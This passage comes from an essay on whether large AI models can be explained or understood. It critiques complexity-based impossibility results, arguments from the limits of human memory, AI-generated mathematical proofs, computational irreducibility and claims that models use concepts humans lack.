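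A short explanation of a complex model can still be accurate. Imagine a model with 40 yes-or-no inputs that outputs "no" unless the first 20 inputs are all "no". When they are all "no", the model looks up its output in a table with one entry for each combination of the other 20 inputs, which somebody filled in by tossing coins. The table has about a million entries, so an exact explanation takes about a million bits. But "it always outputs no" is wrong for only about one in two million possible inputs. If the model has 80 inputs instead, and uses the table when the first 40 are all "no", the exact explanation grows to about a trillion bits, while the short one is wrong for only about one in two trillion possible inputs.

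A function can also be far simpler than the model with 40 inputs and still have no good short approximation. For example, someone could generate a function's outputs from a secret key of 1,000 coin tosses, scrambled so thoroughly that no explanation predicts the outputs much better than guessing unless it contains nearly the whole key.

Vereshchagin and Vitányi prove a general result of this kind. For each string, they plot the fewest possible errors against description length. Nearly all random strings have the same curve, which the table above is based on, but other strings' curves can have almost any shape. This also casts doubt on Rao's suggestion that, past some length, each extra bit of explanation reduces the error by less than the one before. Rao proves only that this is true from some length onwards, which is trivial because the error is zero at every length from K(f) up.

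### What follows for regulation

Rao concludes from the theorems that no regulatory framework can simultaneously pursue unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can interpret, and negligible explanation error. Rao argues that the error becomes significant as a model's complexity rises further above what a person can follow.

The proof doesn't establish this, because its lower limit on the error is the smallest difference that changing a single output could make, which does not grow with the model's complexity. This limit guarantees one wrong output somewhere for a yes-or-no model, but it is zero for a model whose output can vary continuously. The model with 40 inputs shows that a negligible average error is sometimes compatible with both great complexity and a one-line explanation. Rao has proved only that regulators can't always have zero error.

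Rao also suggests that Article 13 of the EU's AI Act may contradict itself, because it requires high-risk systems to be both accurate and transparent enough for users to interpret their output. But this means accuracy at the system's own task, such as assessing loans, and an imperfect explanation doesn't make the system worse at that task. European law also doesn't seem to demand exact explanations, since the Court of Justice required a concise one in the Dun & Bradstreet case.

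Rao's practical advice is better than the theorem behind it. Rao advises regulators to specify how long an explanation may be, how much error they will tolerate and what the explanation is for. A demand for "full explainability" with no stated tolerance implies zero error, and for some models no readable explanation could meet that standard.

### Explaining only the nearby cases

The customer in the Dun & Bradstreet case needed only a local explanation, and Rao argues that local explanations can be much simpler than global ones. The argument concerns models whose output changes smoothly, by at most a constant L times the distance the input moves.

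One crude way to explain such a model globally is to divide the possible inputs into small cells and list one approximate output for each. The list grows exponentially with the number of inputs, and 10 inputs with 100 steps along each already give 100¹⁰ cells. Some smooth functions need explanations of roughly this length, but many don't. A weighted sum of 10 inputs needs only its 10 weights. Real data can also shorten the list, because they often fill only a small part of the input space. If a model takes 1,000 measurements as inputs but they effectively vary in only 10 ways, the list grows as it would with 10 inputs.

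Rao claims that the explanation length needed to keep the error within δ, in a neighbourhood of radius r around one input, grows only with the logarithm of Lr/δ. The proof works if r is at most δ/L, because a single number is then close enough for the whole neighbourhood. Rao divides a larger neighbourhood into smaller ones and counts the instructions for finding the right one, but leaves out the outputs that the explanation would have to store for each.

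The part Rao does prove is not much use to a loan applicant. The network that refused Ewa can change its risk score by up to about 43 points for each unit of distance. If she tolerates an error of 5 points, the proof covers only people whose debts are within about $117 of hers, and the explanation is "their risk is about 60". That explanation doesn't help her find out that owing $2,000 less would have got her the loan.

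Still, a local explanation can be shorter because it leaves out whatever matters only in other cases. In the model with 40 inputs, one sentence can completely explain the result for anyone whose first input is "yes", without the table.

### An inequality for single outputs

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, published in May, bring in how well the model performs. They prove an inequality from which they conclude that four things can't all be true at once:

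- The environment is complex, meaning that the right outputs are hard to describe even for someone who has the inputs.
- The model performs well.
- People can interpret the explanation.
- The explanation is completely faithful, meaning that a fixed program can use it to compute the model's output probabilities as precisely as anyone likes.

The argument uses the length of an explanation in place of its interpretability, because interpretability is hard to define. Its premise is that a short explanation may still be unclear, but nobody can interpret one that is too long to read or remember.

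The proof turns an explanation into a way of compressing the model's output. Let Q(y|x) be the probability that the model gives output y for input x. Anyone who knows these probabilities can give short codes to likely outputs and long codes to unlikely ones. For example, if four outputs have probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, they can have the codes 0, 10, 110 and 111. In general, output y gets a code of about −log₂ Q(y|x) bits.

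A completely faithful explanation of what the model does with x lets a program compute the probabilities, and from them the whole code. The explanation and the code for y are therefore enough to reproduce y, together with a decoding program of fixed length and a few bits to mark where the explanation ends. No such package can be shorter than C(y|x), the length of the shortest program that produces y from x. This gives

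−log Q(y|x) + length + 2 log(length + 1) ≥ C(y|x) + constant

where "length" is the length of the explanation in bits, and the constant is the same for every model, input and output. If the right output has a complexity of 10,000 bits and the model gives it a probability of 1 in 1,024, the first term is only 10. The explanation must then be at least about 9,960 bits long, apart from the constant.

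Suzuki and Wang average this over the inputs and outputs a model will handle. If the right outputs are complex on average and the model gives them high probabilities, completely faithful explanations must be long on average. They conclude that in most applications people should give up complete faithfulness and explain only the parts of a model's behaviour that matter. They also want AI governance to be based on the assumption that explanations will always be incomplete.

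### How long is too long

To show how much people can read and remember, Suzuki and Wang start from an average reading speed of 238 words a minute for non-fiction. At 4.6 characters a word and 7 bits a character, someone reading day and night would read about 4 billion bits a year. For memory, they use the world record for reciting digits of pi.

| What someone would read | Bits | Time without a break |
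|---|---|---|
| 70,000 digits of pi, the record for memorising them | 233,000 | 30 minutes |
| The adding network's 227,000 weights, at 32 bits each | 7.3 million | 16 hours |
| 1 billion weights, at 16 bits each | 16 billion | 4 years |
| 7 billion weights, at 4 bits each | 28 billion | 7 years |
| 7 billion weights, at 8 bits each | 56 billion | 14 years |

Suzuki and Wang call a model with 7 billion weights extremely small by the standards of 2026. Its code and weights are a completely faithful explanation of it, but given these figures, nobody could use them as one. How much notes, computers and colleagues could help is a separate question. It doesn't follow from the figures that every exact explanation would be as long as the weights, because that depends on how large C(y|x) is.

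### What the inequality requires in practice

C(y|x) can't exceed the length of the output by more than a constant, because a program can contain the output and print it. If the output is "yes" or "no", C(y|x) is at most one bit plus a constant. The inequality then places no limit on the explanation, however large the model is and however complicated the reasons for its output. Ewa's refusal is a yes-or-no output, as are many decisions for which the law requires explanations.

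Even for a 1,000-word essay, the inequality never requires an explanation longer than the essay itself, which takes about four minutes to read, and it often requires a much shorter one. If someone asks a model for 100 random digits, C(y|x) will probably be about 332 bits. But a model that picks every digit with equal probability gives any particular answer a probability of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, so −log Q is also about 332 bits, and the explanation "every digit is equally likely" is enough.

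The inequality is strongest when there is only one right answer and that answer is long and has no pattern. Suzuki and Wang construct such a case to show that their limit can be much higher than the one from ordinary information theory. A model that gives this answer with near certainty must in effect contain it, and so must any exact explanation of the model's behavior on that input.

Their argument is stronger for global explanations, which they note must be at least about as long as the longest local explanation. We can treat a million questions as a single input and the million answers as a single output. If each answer contains 10 bits that nobody could work out from the questions or the other answers, an exact global explanation of a model that answers them all correctly needs about 10 million bits. This fits Lillicrap and Kording's view that trained weights are hard to describe briefly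 because most of the information in them comes from the world.

Suzuki and Wang admit that their measure of complexity is practically impossible to compute, so nobody can calculate how much of this information a language model contains. They rely instead on the hypothesis that no short program will ever write good text, because no program did before large models. This is plausible, but it is weaker evidence than the inequality, since there might be a short program that nobody has found.

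They also suggest applying the inequality to a model's internal workings by counting its internal states as part of the output. The output can then be very long even when the answer is just "yes". For one sum in the adding network, the activations of the 512 units alone take 16,384 bits, at 32 bits each. This extension is mathematically valid, but it changes what the result means. The environment determines the right answer to a sum but not a right value for the activation of unit 300, so the conditions about the environment and good performance no longer apply to that part of the output. The result becomes a limit on how briefly anyone can reproduce all the network's activations.

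Few people who want to understand a network need an explanation this exact, since it would include all the noise from training. Even explanatory faithfulness requires only that the explanation's own intermediate values match the network's. In the rotation account of the adding network, those values are a handful of sines and cosines.

### Long lists that nobody finds mysterious

Both papers treat a long description as one that people can't understand. Suzuki and Wang consider the objection that a long explanation might be regular, such as "01" repeated a million times. They reply that a regular explanation would have a short equivalent, which their inequality rules out when the other conditions hold. In replying this way, they assume that people can't understand a long explanation that has no short equivalent.

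A telephone directory is a counterexample to this argument. A directory with 100,000 seven-digit numbers contains 700,000 digits, ten times the record for reciting pi from memory. Hardly any pattern connects the names to the numbers, so no program much shorter than the directory could reproduce it. Yet anyone who can use the directory understands it completely without memorizing the numbers. They know how to look up a number, what each entry means, and that changing one person's number leaves the others unchanged.

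A short description can be much harder to understand than a long one. The rules of Go fit on a page, and a short program could in principle play perfectly by searching every possible continuation. Perfect play therefore has a low Kolmogorov complexity, and by Rao's measure it is easy to interpret. But the program would never finish in practice, and reading it wouldn't tell anyone why a particular move was best. Kolmogorov complexity doesn't account for how long a program takes to run, which Suzuki and Wang list as a limitation of their work. It also doesn't account for how hard the program's ideas are to learn, although new concepts slowed people down in the experiments of Lage and colleagues.

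The adding network shows the difference between length and difficulty. A person could read all its weights in two or three working days and still not know how it adds. The rotation account takes a few minutes to read, but it is an idealisation, so it is not exact.

The theorems establish that if the shortest program for a model's behaviour is too long for a person to take in, any explanation short enough to take in will be wrong about some outputs, and no future tool can change this. This limit matters most to someone who needs a guarantee covering every input, because the outputs a short explanation gets wrong might include the dangerous ones.

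Suzuki and Wang leave the question of how good a shorter explanation can be to future work, but there are some reasons for optimism. Vereshchagin and Vitányi show that, among descriptions of a given length, the one with the fewest errors also captures the most regularities in the data. Suzuki and Wang also prove that in some environments a model can perform almost perfectly and still have a completely faithful explanation far shorter than any exact description of the environment. Giving up a tiny amount of performance can therefore sometimes make an exact explanation much shorter.

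How much a short explanation of a large language model misses depends on where the model's complexity comes from. If most of it comes from stored facts, a person could understand how the model looks up and combines facts without knowing them all. A short explanation will miss much more if the model's ways of combining facts are themselves a vast collection of special cases. Researchers can find out which is closer to the truth only by studying actual models.

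## The argument from the limits of human minds

The length of an explanation matters only because somebody has to take it in. Another argument therefore starts from people instead of programs:

1. A person can hold only so much in mind at once.
2. To comprehend some models fully, a person would have to hold more than that in mind.
3. So no person can fully comprehend those models.

Hardly anyone disputes the first premise. A common estimate is that short-term memory holds about seven items. The second premise is harder to judge because it depends on what it means to comprehend a model "fully".

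### Yampolskiy's two impossibility claims

The computer scientist Yampolskiy (2019) argues in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* that AI systems far more intelligent than people will make some decisions that people can never understand. The paper defines *unexplainability* as the impossibility of explaining certain decisions in a way that is both completely accurate and comprehensible, and *incomprehensibility* as the impossibility of any human completely understanding a completely accurate explanation of certain decisions. If "comprehensible" means comprehensible to humans, the two definitions are nearly equivalent. The main difference is that unexplainability concerns the explainer, who has to simplify and so distorts the explanation, while incomprehensibility concerns the listener, who cannot follow an accurate one.

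To illustrate unexplainability, Yampolskiy imagines a lender's network that uses a hundred facts about each applicant. A list of all hundred facts and the network's weights would be useless, so the system gives only the top one or two. Yampolskiy calls this inaccurate because the other 98 facts also contributed and could have changed the decision. But they could have changed it only in some cases. Suppose the lender refuses anyone with a risk above 50, two facts bring an applicant's risk to 65, and the other 98 could lower it by at most 10 in total. Then "these two facts were enough, whatever the other 98 were" is short and completely accurate. If the other 98 could lower the risk by 20, the same sentence would be false. The example therefore shows that short explanations can be inaccurate, but Yampolskiy needs a stronger claim.

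The case for incomprehensibility rests largely on a gap in intelligence. Yampolskiy compares people with small children who ask where babies come from, and predicts that people will be unable to understand any concept that requires an IQ above 250, since nobody has scored that high. But IQ ranks people against each other, and there is no accepted way to place concepts on that scale. The comparison with children is also hard to interpret. A five-year-old who cannot follow an account of fertilisation usually can at fifteen, partly because the brain has matured and partly because the child has learned about cells.

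Yampolskiy's comparison with simple computers is more exact. A *finite-state automaton* is a machine with a fixed number of internal states and no other memory. It cannot check whether the brackets in an arbitrarily long formula pair up, because it eventually runs out of states for counting the open ones. More powerful machines can, and Yampolskiy thinks a superintelligence would similarly be beyond us. But the most powerful machine in the standard comparison, the Turing machine, is a finite-state automaton with an unlimited tape to read and write on. A person who can remember only seven things can likewise check brackets of any depth with pencil and paper, by making a mark for each opening bracket and crossing one out for each closing bracket. Yampolskiy concedes that people with infinite time would be in the same class as the superintelligence, so the comparison shows only a practical limit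 on what people can understand.

Yampolskiy also treats the ideal explanation of a decision as a proof that it was correct. A chess program might justify sacrificing its queen by proving that this forces checkmate in 12 moves. Gödel proved that, for any reasonable set of axioms for arithmetic, some true statements about numbers can't be proved from those axioms, and Yampolskiy infers that some decisions have no explanation. The survey *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) notes that both of Yampolskiy's results depend on equating explanation with proof. Equating them seems wrong when the question is why a model did something. A proof that the sacrifice wins shows that it was a good move, but the program might have chosen it by a crude rule and been lucky. Gödel's theorem also doesn't stop us from proving that a particular network turns a particular input into a particular output, because we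 can do the arithmetic.

### What "fully" requires

If fully comprehending something means having all its details in mind at once, nobody fully comprehends anything complicated. No biologist can keep track of every molecule in a living cell, and no programmer has every line of a modern operating system in mind. Even the 3,510 transistors of the MOS 6502 are too many to picture at once, yet engineers understand that chip at every level. In this sense, the argument's conclusion is true of large models, but it is equally true of many things that people understand well enough to repair.

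Yampolskiy has also argued that a human mind has a finite number of possible states, so it can never fully understand a mind that has many more. This would follow if understanding something required a separate mental state for each of its states. But someone who understands addition can add numbers they have never seen, and there are infinitely many pairs of numbers to add.

A more useful standard is that a person can correctly answer any question about why the model behaves as it does, given time to look things up. The total number of parts then matters less than how many of them the person has to consider together. For example, suppose two functions each take 20 yes-or-no inputs. One outputs 1 if an odd number of the inputs are "yes". Changing any input changes the output, so all 20 contribute every time, but a person can go through them in order and remember only whether the number of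 "yes" inputs so far is odd or even. The other looks up its output in a table of about a million entries that somebody filled in by tossing coins. After ten inputs, the person still has to remember all ten, because each of the 1,024 combinations leads to a different part of the table.

So the second premise must be that some models contain steps that combine more things than a person can handle and that nobody can break into smaller steps. This may be true of large neural networks, but neither their size nor the number of factors in each decision proves it.

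### Truths closed to human minds

Some philosophers hold that humans could never grasp certain truths, however long they worked at it. Colin McGinn calls a kind of mind *cognitively closed* to a theory if that mind's ways of forming concepts cannot lead it to understand the theory. Dogs are closed to the properties of electrons. McGinn thinks that there is a true scientific explanation of how the brain produces consciousness, but that humans are closed to it.

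Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, reply that McGinn conflates two kinds of closure. People are *representationally* closed to something if they could never produce a true theory of it, and *psychologically* closed to a theory if they could never grasp it intuitively. McGinn's evidence is that the problem is bewildering, which at most shows psychological closure. Physicists can describe particles accurately with Schrödinger's equation even if nobody can intuitively grasp how a particle could be in two places at once. Mathematicians can calculate with infinity without being able to picture infinite space. Intuitions can also change, since it once seemed just as absurd that the earth moves or that solid objects are mostly empty space. Vlerick's earlier paper, *Biological constraints do not entail cognitive closure* (2014), connects this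 question with the "extended mind", the idea that tools such as notebooks can be part of a person's thinking.

This reply is only partly reassuring about neural networks. Engineers who have a network's weights already have a complete and true representation of it. They lack something closer to the intuitive grasp that Vlerick and Boudry set aside. But a person can have abilities that go beyond having a true representation without finding the theory intuitive. A physicist who cannot picture a particle in two places may still be able to predict how changing an experiment would affect its result, sometimes without an exact calculation. Earlier accounts of understanding required abilities like these.

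McGinn's own explanation of cognitive closure also gives little reason to expect it for neural networks. McGinn holds that human minds understand things by breaking them down into simple elements that combine according to laws, and that this method fails for consciousness. A neural network, however, is made of simple elements that combine according to known laws. People may still lack the concepts to describe what those elements do together, but that would be a separate argument from McGinn's.

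### Chunks and records

Most people cannot memorise the digits 149217761945 at a glance, but they can easily remember them as the years 1492, 1776 and 1945. Psychologists call this grouping *chunking*. Nanda and colleagues did something similar when they described the adding network in terms of five frequencies instead of 512 units.

Chunking can greatly shorten an argument. In October 2026, OpenAI released a 49-page AI-generated proof of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. Within weeks, the mathematician Maksym Radziwiłł had summarised the argument in half a page, according to Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann*. The summary presumably helps only people who already know a lot of number theory. Similarly, Park (2026) argues in *Automation Without Understanding* that researchers could decode the adding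 network only because they recognised the mathematics of waves in it.

A chunk is useful only if people can mostly ignore what is inside it. Nobody needs to think about the separate digits of 1776 to remember the year. A group of units in a network may affect the rest of it in so many ways that any short summary of the group leaves out something important.

Written records also ease the limits of memory by letting people deal with one part at a time. But someone still has to know which part to look at and what it means. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes it as roughly 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The organisation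 that develops Lean confirmed the proof the next day. Yet *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Mathematicians are in much the same position as engineers who have a full copy of a network's weights.

People who cannot understand a proof now may be able to understand it later. In interviews reported in HeadTopics' *AIによるリーマン予想証明の可能性と人間的理解のジレンマ*, the mathematician Daniel Litt distinguishes two reasons why people might fail to understand a proof: it might be badly explained, or it might be so complex that nobody could get through it in a lifetime. The length of a first version does not show which reason applies. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge's written version runs to about 60,000 pages, but Alpöge bets that most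 of it is unnecessary. The weights of a large network may likewise be a bad presentation of something simpler, or the network may really be that complicated.

A readable account of a long record may be unfaithful to it. OpenAI released a written proof about the Navier-Stokes equations for fluids along with Lean code. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen found that the code and the paper do not correspond. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, but someone who studied the paper would have learned a different argument from the one the computer checked.

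### Who understands the classification of finite simple groups?

People can divide up a subject that is too large for one person. The classification of finite simple groups is probably the most extreme example in mathematics. A group is a collection of transformations that people can combine and undo, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, and the classification theorem sorts them into 18 infinite families and 26 exceptions. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) puts the original proof at roughly 15,000 pages, in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Nobody had read all of it, according to Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026).

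The work was possible because a mathematician who uses a colleague's theorem needs only its statement. In 1963, Walter Feit and John Thompson proved that every finite simple group has an even number of members unless it belongs to the simplest family, the cyclic groups. Anyone could build on that statement without following the proof. In *Big mathematics*, Remmert and Waldecker therefore treat trust and consensus as an important part of the theorem's history.

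This arrangement had weaknesses. Mathematicians announced in 1983 that the proof was complete, but Huxiu reports that it had a gap, and that filling it in 2004 took another 1,221 pages. According to a message in the Lean community's chat archive, many experts left the field after the announcement, although apparently only an expert could extract the details from the literature. Some of those who remained tried to preserve what they knew. Four of them, including Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, published a 350-page overview, which Scientific American called the short version. Thomas reports in *Rewriting the enormous theorem* that Solomon also worked on rewriting the whole proof.

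In October 2026, the company Axiom released a complete version in Lean. Its staff had directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days, and the result was about 43.1 million lines long. The work exposed many small errors and 34 more serious departures from the published arguments. The worst was in a 1986 proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem, where a key claim was false. The error had gone unnoticed for forty years, even though the classification depended on that theorem. Huxiu reports that Lyons and Solomon worked with Axiom on a new theorem to fill the gap.

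No person fully comprehends the classification, but it is misleading to say that nobody understands it. A specialist can explain why one part is true, and the people who wrote the overview can explain how the parts fit together. Between them, they can presumably answer most questions about the proof, though none of them could do it alone. Beisbart's objection about scientists and their computers applies here too, since an ability that people have together is not one that each of them has. But the shared ability is real, because when the false claim came to light, there were people who knew enough to help repair the proof. Shared understanding is fragile, since part of it can disappear whenever an expert retires.

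The four-colour theorem is a different case. The theorem is that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with a computer that checked a huge number of cases. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that no mathematician could survey this proof, meaning read it through and confirm every step. Believing the theorem therefore depends partly on evidence that the computer is reliable, much as believing an experimental result depends on the instruments being reliable. Tymoczko compared this to a community of Martians who accept a theorem because a genius called Simon says it is true.

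Lean is a better authority than Simon, because programmers have written its checking core in several languages and can compare the results. But a better check on the proof does not make it easier to understand. HeadTopics reports Terence Tao's view that the four-colour theorem still has no conceptually clear proof. Mathematicians do understand the plan of the existing proof, including why the cases checked by the computer are enough. Some mathematician had at least written and thought through each part of the classification, but nobody had worked through all of the computer's cases by hand. The four-colour proof is therefore closer than the classification to a database of 30 million feature descriptions that nobody reads.

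De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further than Tymoczko and argue that a proof has to be intelligible and give people insight. This seems too strict, because people can know that a theorem is true without knowing why. Humphreys draws nearly the opposite lesson about science in general. According to Buijsman and Durán, he holds that science now relies on computational methods that "transcend our own abilities", so a theory of knowledge centred on humans is no longer viable. Even if he is right about knowledge, a person who relies on such a method may not understand what it does.

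A hundred researchers could divide up a large neural network in the same way, but only if its parts produce results that people can state briefly. Mathematicians wrote their articles to end in such results. Training does not require a network to have any, though researchers have still found some. When Haiku adds two numbers, one path estimates the sum and another computes its last digit, so one person could study each path and a third could study how they combine. Nobody knows how much of a language model can be divided this neatly.

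### Computations without a shortcut

Stephen Wolfram has a different reason for doubting that people can understand trained networks. Some computations have a shortcut, such as the formula for adding up the numbers from 1 to n. Wolfram calls a computation *irreducible* if nobody can find its result with much less work than carrying it out. According to Cheng's summary in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026), Wolfram argued in 2024 that insisting on understandable machine learning would cut it off from the power of irreducible computations. Training keeps whatever weights reduce the error, and these need not carry out a computation that anyone can summarise.

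One of Wolfram's favourite examples is a rule for rows of 0s and 1s. Each new digit depends on three digits in the row above: the one directly above it and that digit's two neighbours. The new digit is 1 if exactly one of these statements is true: the left neighbour is 1; at least one of the other two digits is 1. Starting from a single 1 among 0s, the first five rows are:

```
    1
   111
  11001
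 1101111
110010001
```

The middle digits go 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 and continue with no obvious pattern. Wolfram thinks that finding the middle digit of the millionth row takes roughly as much work as computing all the rows before it. A small change to the rule can create a shortcut. If the new digit is 1 whenever exactly one of the two *neighbours* above is 1, then after 1,024 steps the row contains only two 1s, each 1,024 places from the centre.

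Wolfram's rule, like a program for perfect play in Go, is short and exact but can take a lot of work to apply, so irreducibility is a different obstacle from length. A person who knows the rule can work out any digit, as Chloe can work out any credit score with a calculator, but unlike Dev, that person cannot see the result in advance. Irreducibility would be a serious obstacle for someone who wants to know what a network will do on inputs nobody has tried.

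But irreducibility need not affect every question. In Wolfram's example, every row after the first begins with 11. The leftmost digit of each new row has 0, 0 and 1 above it, which gives 1, and the next has 0, 1 and some third digit above it, which gives 1 whatever the third digit is. Someone can therefore predict the first two digits of the millionth row without computing any of the earlier rows. A network could be unpredictable in detail and still have similar regularities in the behaviour that matters to people.

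Wolfram's argument also shows only that trained networks may rely on computations with no shortcut. The adding network could have done so, but it learned to add by rotation. Its task had a neat solution, and many language model tasks may not, so this one case is weak evidence about language models.

### Could a set of rules match a language model?

Cheng draws a stronger conclusion, that the valuable capabilities of language models are exactly the ones nobody can explain. He compares language models with *expert systems*, programs that engineers built in the 1980s by interviewing experts and writing down their knowledge as if-then rules. If someone could fully explain a language model, Cheng argues, a set of human-readable rules would describe its behaviour on every input, and those rules would be equivalent to an expert system. But expert systems have proved much weaker than language models,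 so no such rules can exist.

The argument's weak step is its appeal to history. Engineers' failure to write rules as good as a language model is evidence about the rules they wrote, but the argument depends on a claim about every possible set of rules. That claim is false if any exact rules count, because a language model's weights, together with instructions for multiplying and adding them, are already a set of rules that matches the model perfectly. Yampolskiy notes that people could in principle convert any network into a huge tree of "if" statements, which would be readable but not understandable.

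Cheng could reply that only rules people can understand should count, but the history of expert systems doesn't show that such rules are impossible either. Cheng cites the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that "we know more than we can tell", which explains well why the interviews failed. But people can still discover rules that the experts couldn't state. English speakers usually can't explain why they say "big red ball" and not "red big ball", yet linguists worked out the order of adjectives by comparing what people say. Nanda and colleagues likewise found the adding network's method by studying the network.

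Cheng's deeper reason is that language and logic consist of separate symbols, while a network works with continuous quantities. No geometric concept exactly fits the shape of a watermelon, for example. But a few symbols can describe some continuous shapes exactly, as x² + y² = 1 describes a circle, and computers store each weight in a fixed number of bits anyway. Cheng's other main example is Cook Ding, a butcher in an ancient Chinese text, whose every cut depends on the angle of his wrist, the wear of the blade and the build of the ox. Cheng accepts that a thick enough manual could in theory cover every case, though nobody could write it in practice. The obstacle is then the manual's size. A similar obstacle is plausible for language models, but this is the argument about length again.

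Even if no understandable rules captured everything a model does, what they missed might not be valuable. For example, rules that reproduced all of a model's good answers but none of its random mistakes would be incomplete, yet they would leave out nothing anyone wanted.

Cheng also argues that having a more powerful AI system explain the model would not help, because that system would then need explaining too, and so on without end. But people can use an explanation without understanding its source if they can check the explanation itself. Nobody needed to understand Axiom's agents to accept their proof, because a comparatively small program had checked every step. The compact proofs of Gross and colleagues provide a similar check on explanations of very small networks. For language models, researchers still have to rely on interventions, which test an explanation only on the cases they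 try.

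## The argument that models use concepts people lack

An explanation can be exact and short enough to remember but still mean nothing to the person reading it. Suppose the bank that refused Ewa switches to a much larger network, and an engineer finds that it refuses applicants exactly when some internal quantity, q, is above 3. The engineer can measure q for anyone and change the decision by raising or lowering q inside the network. But the applicants with a high q seem to have nothing in common. If the network sorts people by a distinction that nobody can grasp, the rule "q is above 3" is useless to Ewa, even though it is true and complete.

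### Human, machine and alien concepts

Ayonrinde and Jaburi picture the problem as two overlapping sets of concepts, those a machine understands and those a human interpreter understands. Interpreters can follow whatever the machine does with the concepts in the overlap. The machine's other concepts are unfamiliar to them, but people may be able to learn some of these with effort and good explanations. Schoolchildren now learn the concept of an electron, for example, which nobody had in 1700. *Alien concepts* are the ones that remain incomprehensible.

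Ayonrinde and Jaburi think interpretability research rests on a conjecture they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. Its strong form is that humans can understand *everything* important for the behaviour of certain intelligent systems, given enough time, good explanations and tools such as notes. The weak form covers only *most* of these systems' important behaviour. Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't argue for either form, but they say researchers should consider changing direction if the weak form is false.

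The conjecture is hard to test as it stands. It covers only systems within "some explanatory complexity class", which nobody has defined yet, so a defender could always say that a baffling model falls outside the class. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hope for something like the theory of computation, in which any universal computer can simulate any other, but simulating a model isn't enough to understand it. A person with enough paper and time could simulate any neural network by doing its arithmetic, and would understand it no better than Chloe understands the bank's formula.

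### Locating a representation and saying what it means

In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) ask whether language models contain *xeno-representations*, meaning representations for which no adequate human concept exists. Their most useful point is that locating a representation is different from saying what it means. The engineer has located q, because they can reliably detect and change it, but they cannot yet interpret it. Pierucci and colleagues would count q as a candidate xeno-representation if researchers could find it reliably in many contexts, if changing it had specific effects on the model, and if every attempt to name it gave a weak or unstable result.

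People who make this argument also have a plausible explanation of why researchers keep finding familiar concepts in models. Many methods begin with a concept that somebody has already named, such as refusal or sentiment, and look for activity that matches it. Even when a method needs no labels, researchers tend to judge its results by whether anyone can name them. The list of concepts found so far is therefore a biased sample. This weakens the evidence that models think mostly in human terms, but it isn't evidence that they don't, especially since language models learn mainly from text that people wrote.

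Pierucci and colleagues do not report finding a xeno-representation, and their examples are hypothetical. In one, the same feature responds to a deceptive promise, a deceptive cadence in music, an exception that changes the meaning of a legal rule, and a late branch that changes the result of a computer program. A person might call this "violated expectation", but the model might be using a more precise distinction. Another example, which they call the "echoid", makes distant words more likely to share a feature of their spelling. They admit that people could describe the echoid completely, so it is odd but does not fit their definition.

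The definition also covers representations that have no adequate human concept today but may acquire one later, so a xeno-representation is not necessarily an alien concept. Pierucci and colleagues themselves hope for "eventual semantic understanding" where possible.

### Counting the possible distinctions

Pierucci and colleagues also argue that a network has more possible distinctions than people have descriptions. A *state* is one complete set of activations at some point in the network, and a *property* is any set of states, such as those in which q is above 3. Descriptions are finite strings of symbols, so we could in principle put them all in a numbered list, shortest first. If activations are continuous quantities, there are infinitely many states, and we can pick an endless sequence of them, s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on.

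We can now define a property D that state sₙ has exactly when it lacks the property that description number n picks out. D differs from the first described property at s₁, from the second at s₂, and so on, so no description in the list picks out D. (The sentence that defines D refers to the whole list, so it belongs to a richer language, which has undescribed properties of its own.) This argument is a version of Cantor's proof that some infinities are larger than others.

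The mathematics is correct, but it applies equally to a thermometer. Temperature is also continuous, so some sets of temperatures have no finite description, but this doesn't mean that thermometers use concepts people lack. The more important question is which properties a trained network uses, and the mathematics doesn't settle that.

A real network stores its activations in a fixed number of bits, so it has a finite number of states, N, and 2ᴺ properties. In principle, anyone could describe each property by listing its states. Pierucci and colleagues correctly reply that most of these lists would be far too long to use. But a network can use only the properties that its weights pick out, which are a tiny fraction of the total. For example, a network might have ten units that are each on or off, and a later unit that switches on if a weighted sum of the ten is high enough. The later unit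 has ten weights and a bias, each stored in 8 bits.

| | Number |
|---|---|
| States of the ten units | 2¹⁰ = 1,024 |
| Properties of those states | 2¹⁰²⁴ |
| Bits in the later unit's weights and bias | 11 × 8 = 88 |
| Properties the later unit could pick out, whatever its training | at most 2⁸⁸ |

Whichever property the later unit picks out, somebody can describe it in 88 bits by writing down the weights and bias. The same reasoning holds for a larger network, though the description takes more bits. Every distinction a finite network uses has a finite description, which is the calculation the network uses to make it. So no real network can use a property that is impossible to describe, and the argument supports only the earlier point that some exact descriptions are too long.

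Pierucci and colleagues say that only experiments, not counting, can show whether trained models use distinctions outside human concepts. But their calculation does help to clarify what an alien concept would be. People could, in principle, apply any of a network's distinctions by doing the network's arithmetic. A concept would therefore be alien only if people couldn't see what its cases have in common, or couldn't judge a new case without doing that arithmetic.

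### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

The best evidence that people can learn unfamiliar machine concepts comes from chess. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned the game by playing against itself, without studying human games, and plays far better than any person. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues extracted some of AlphaZero's concepts and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

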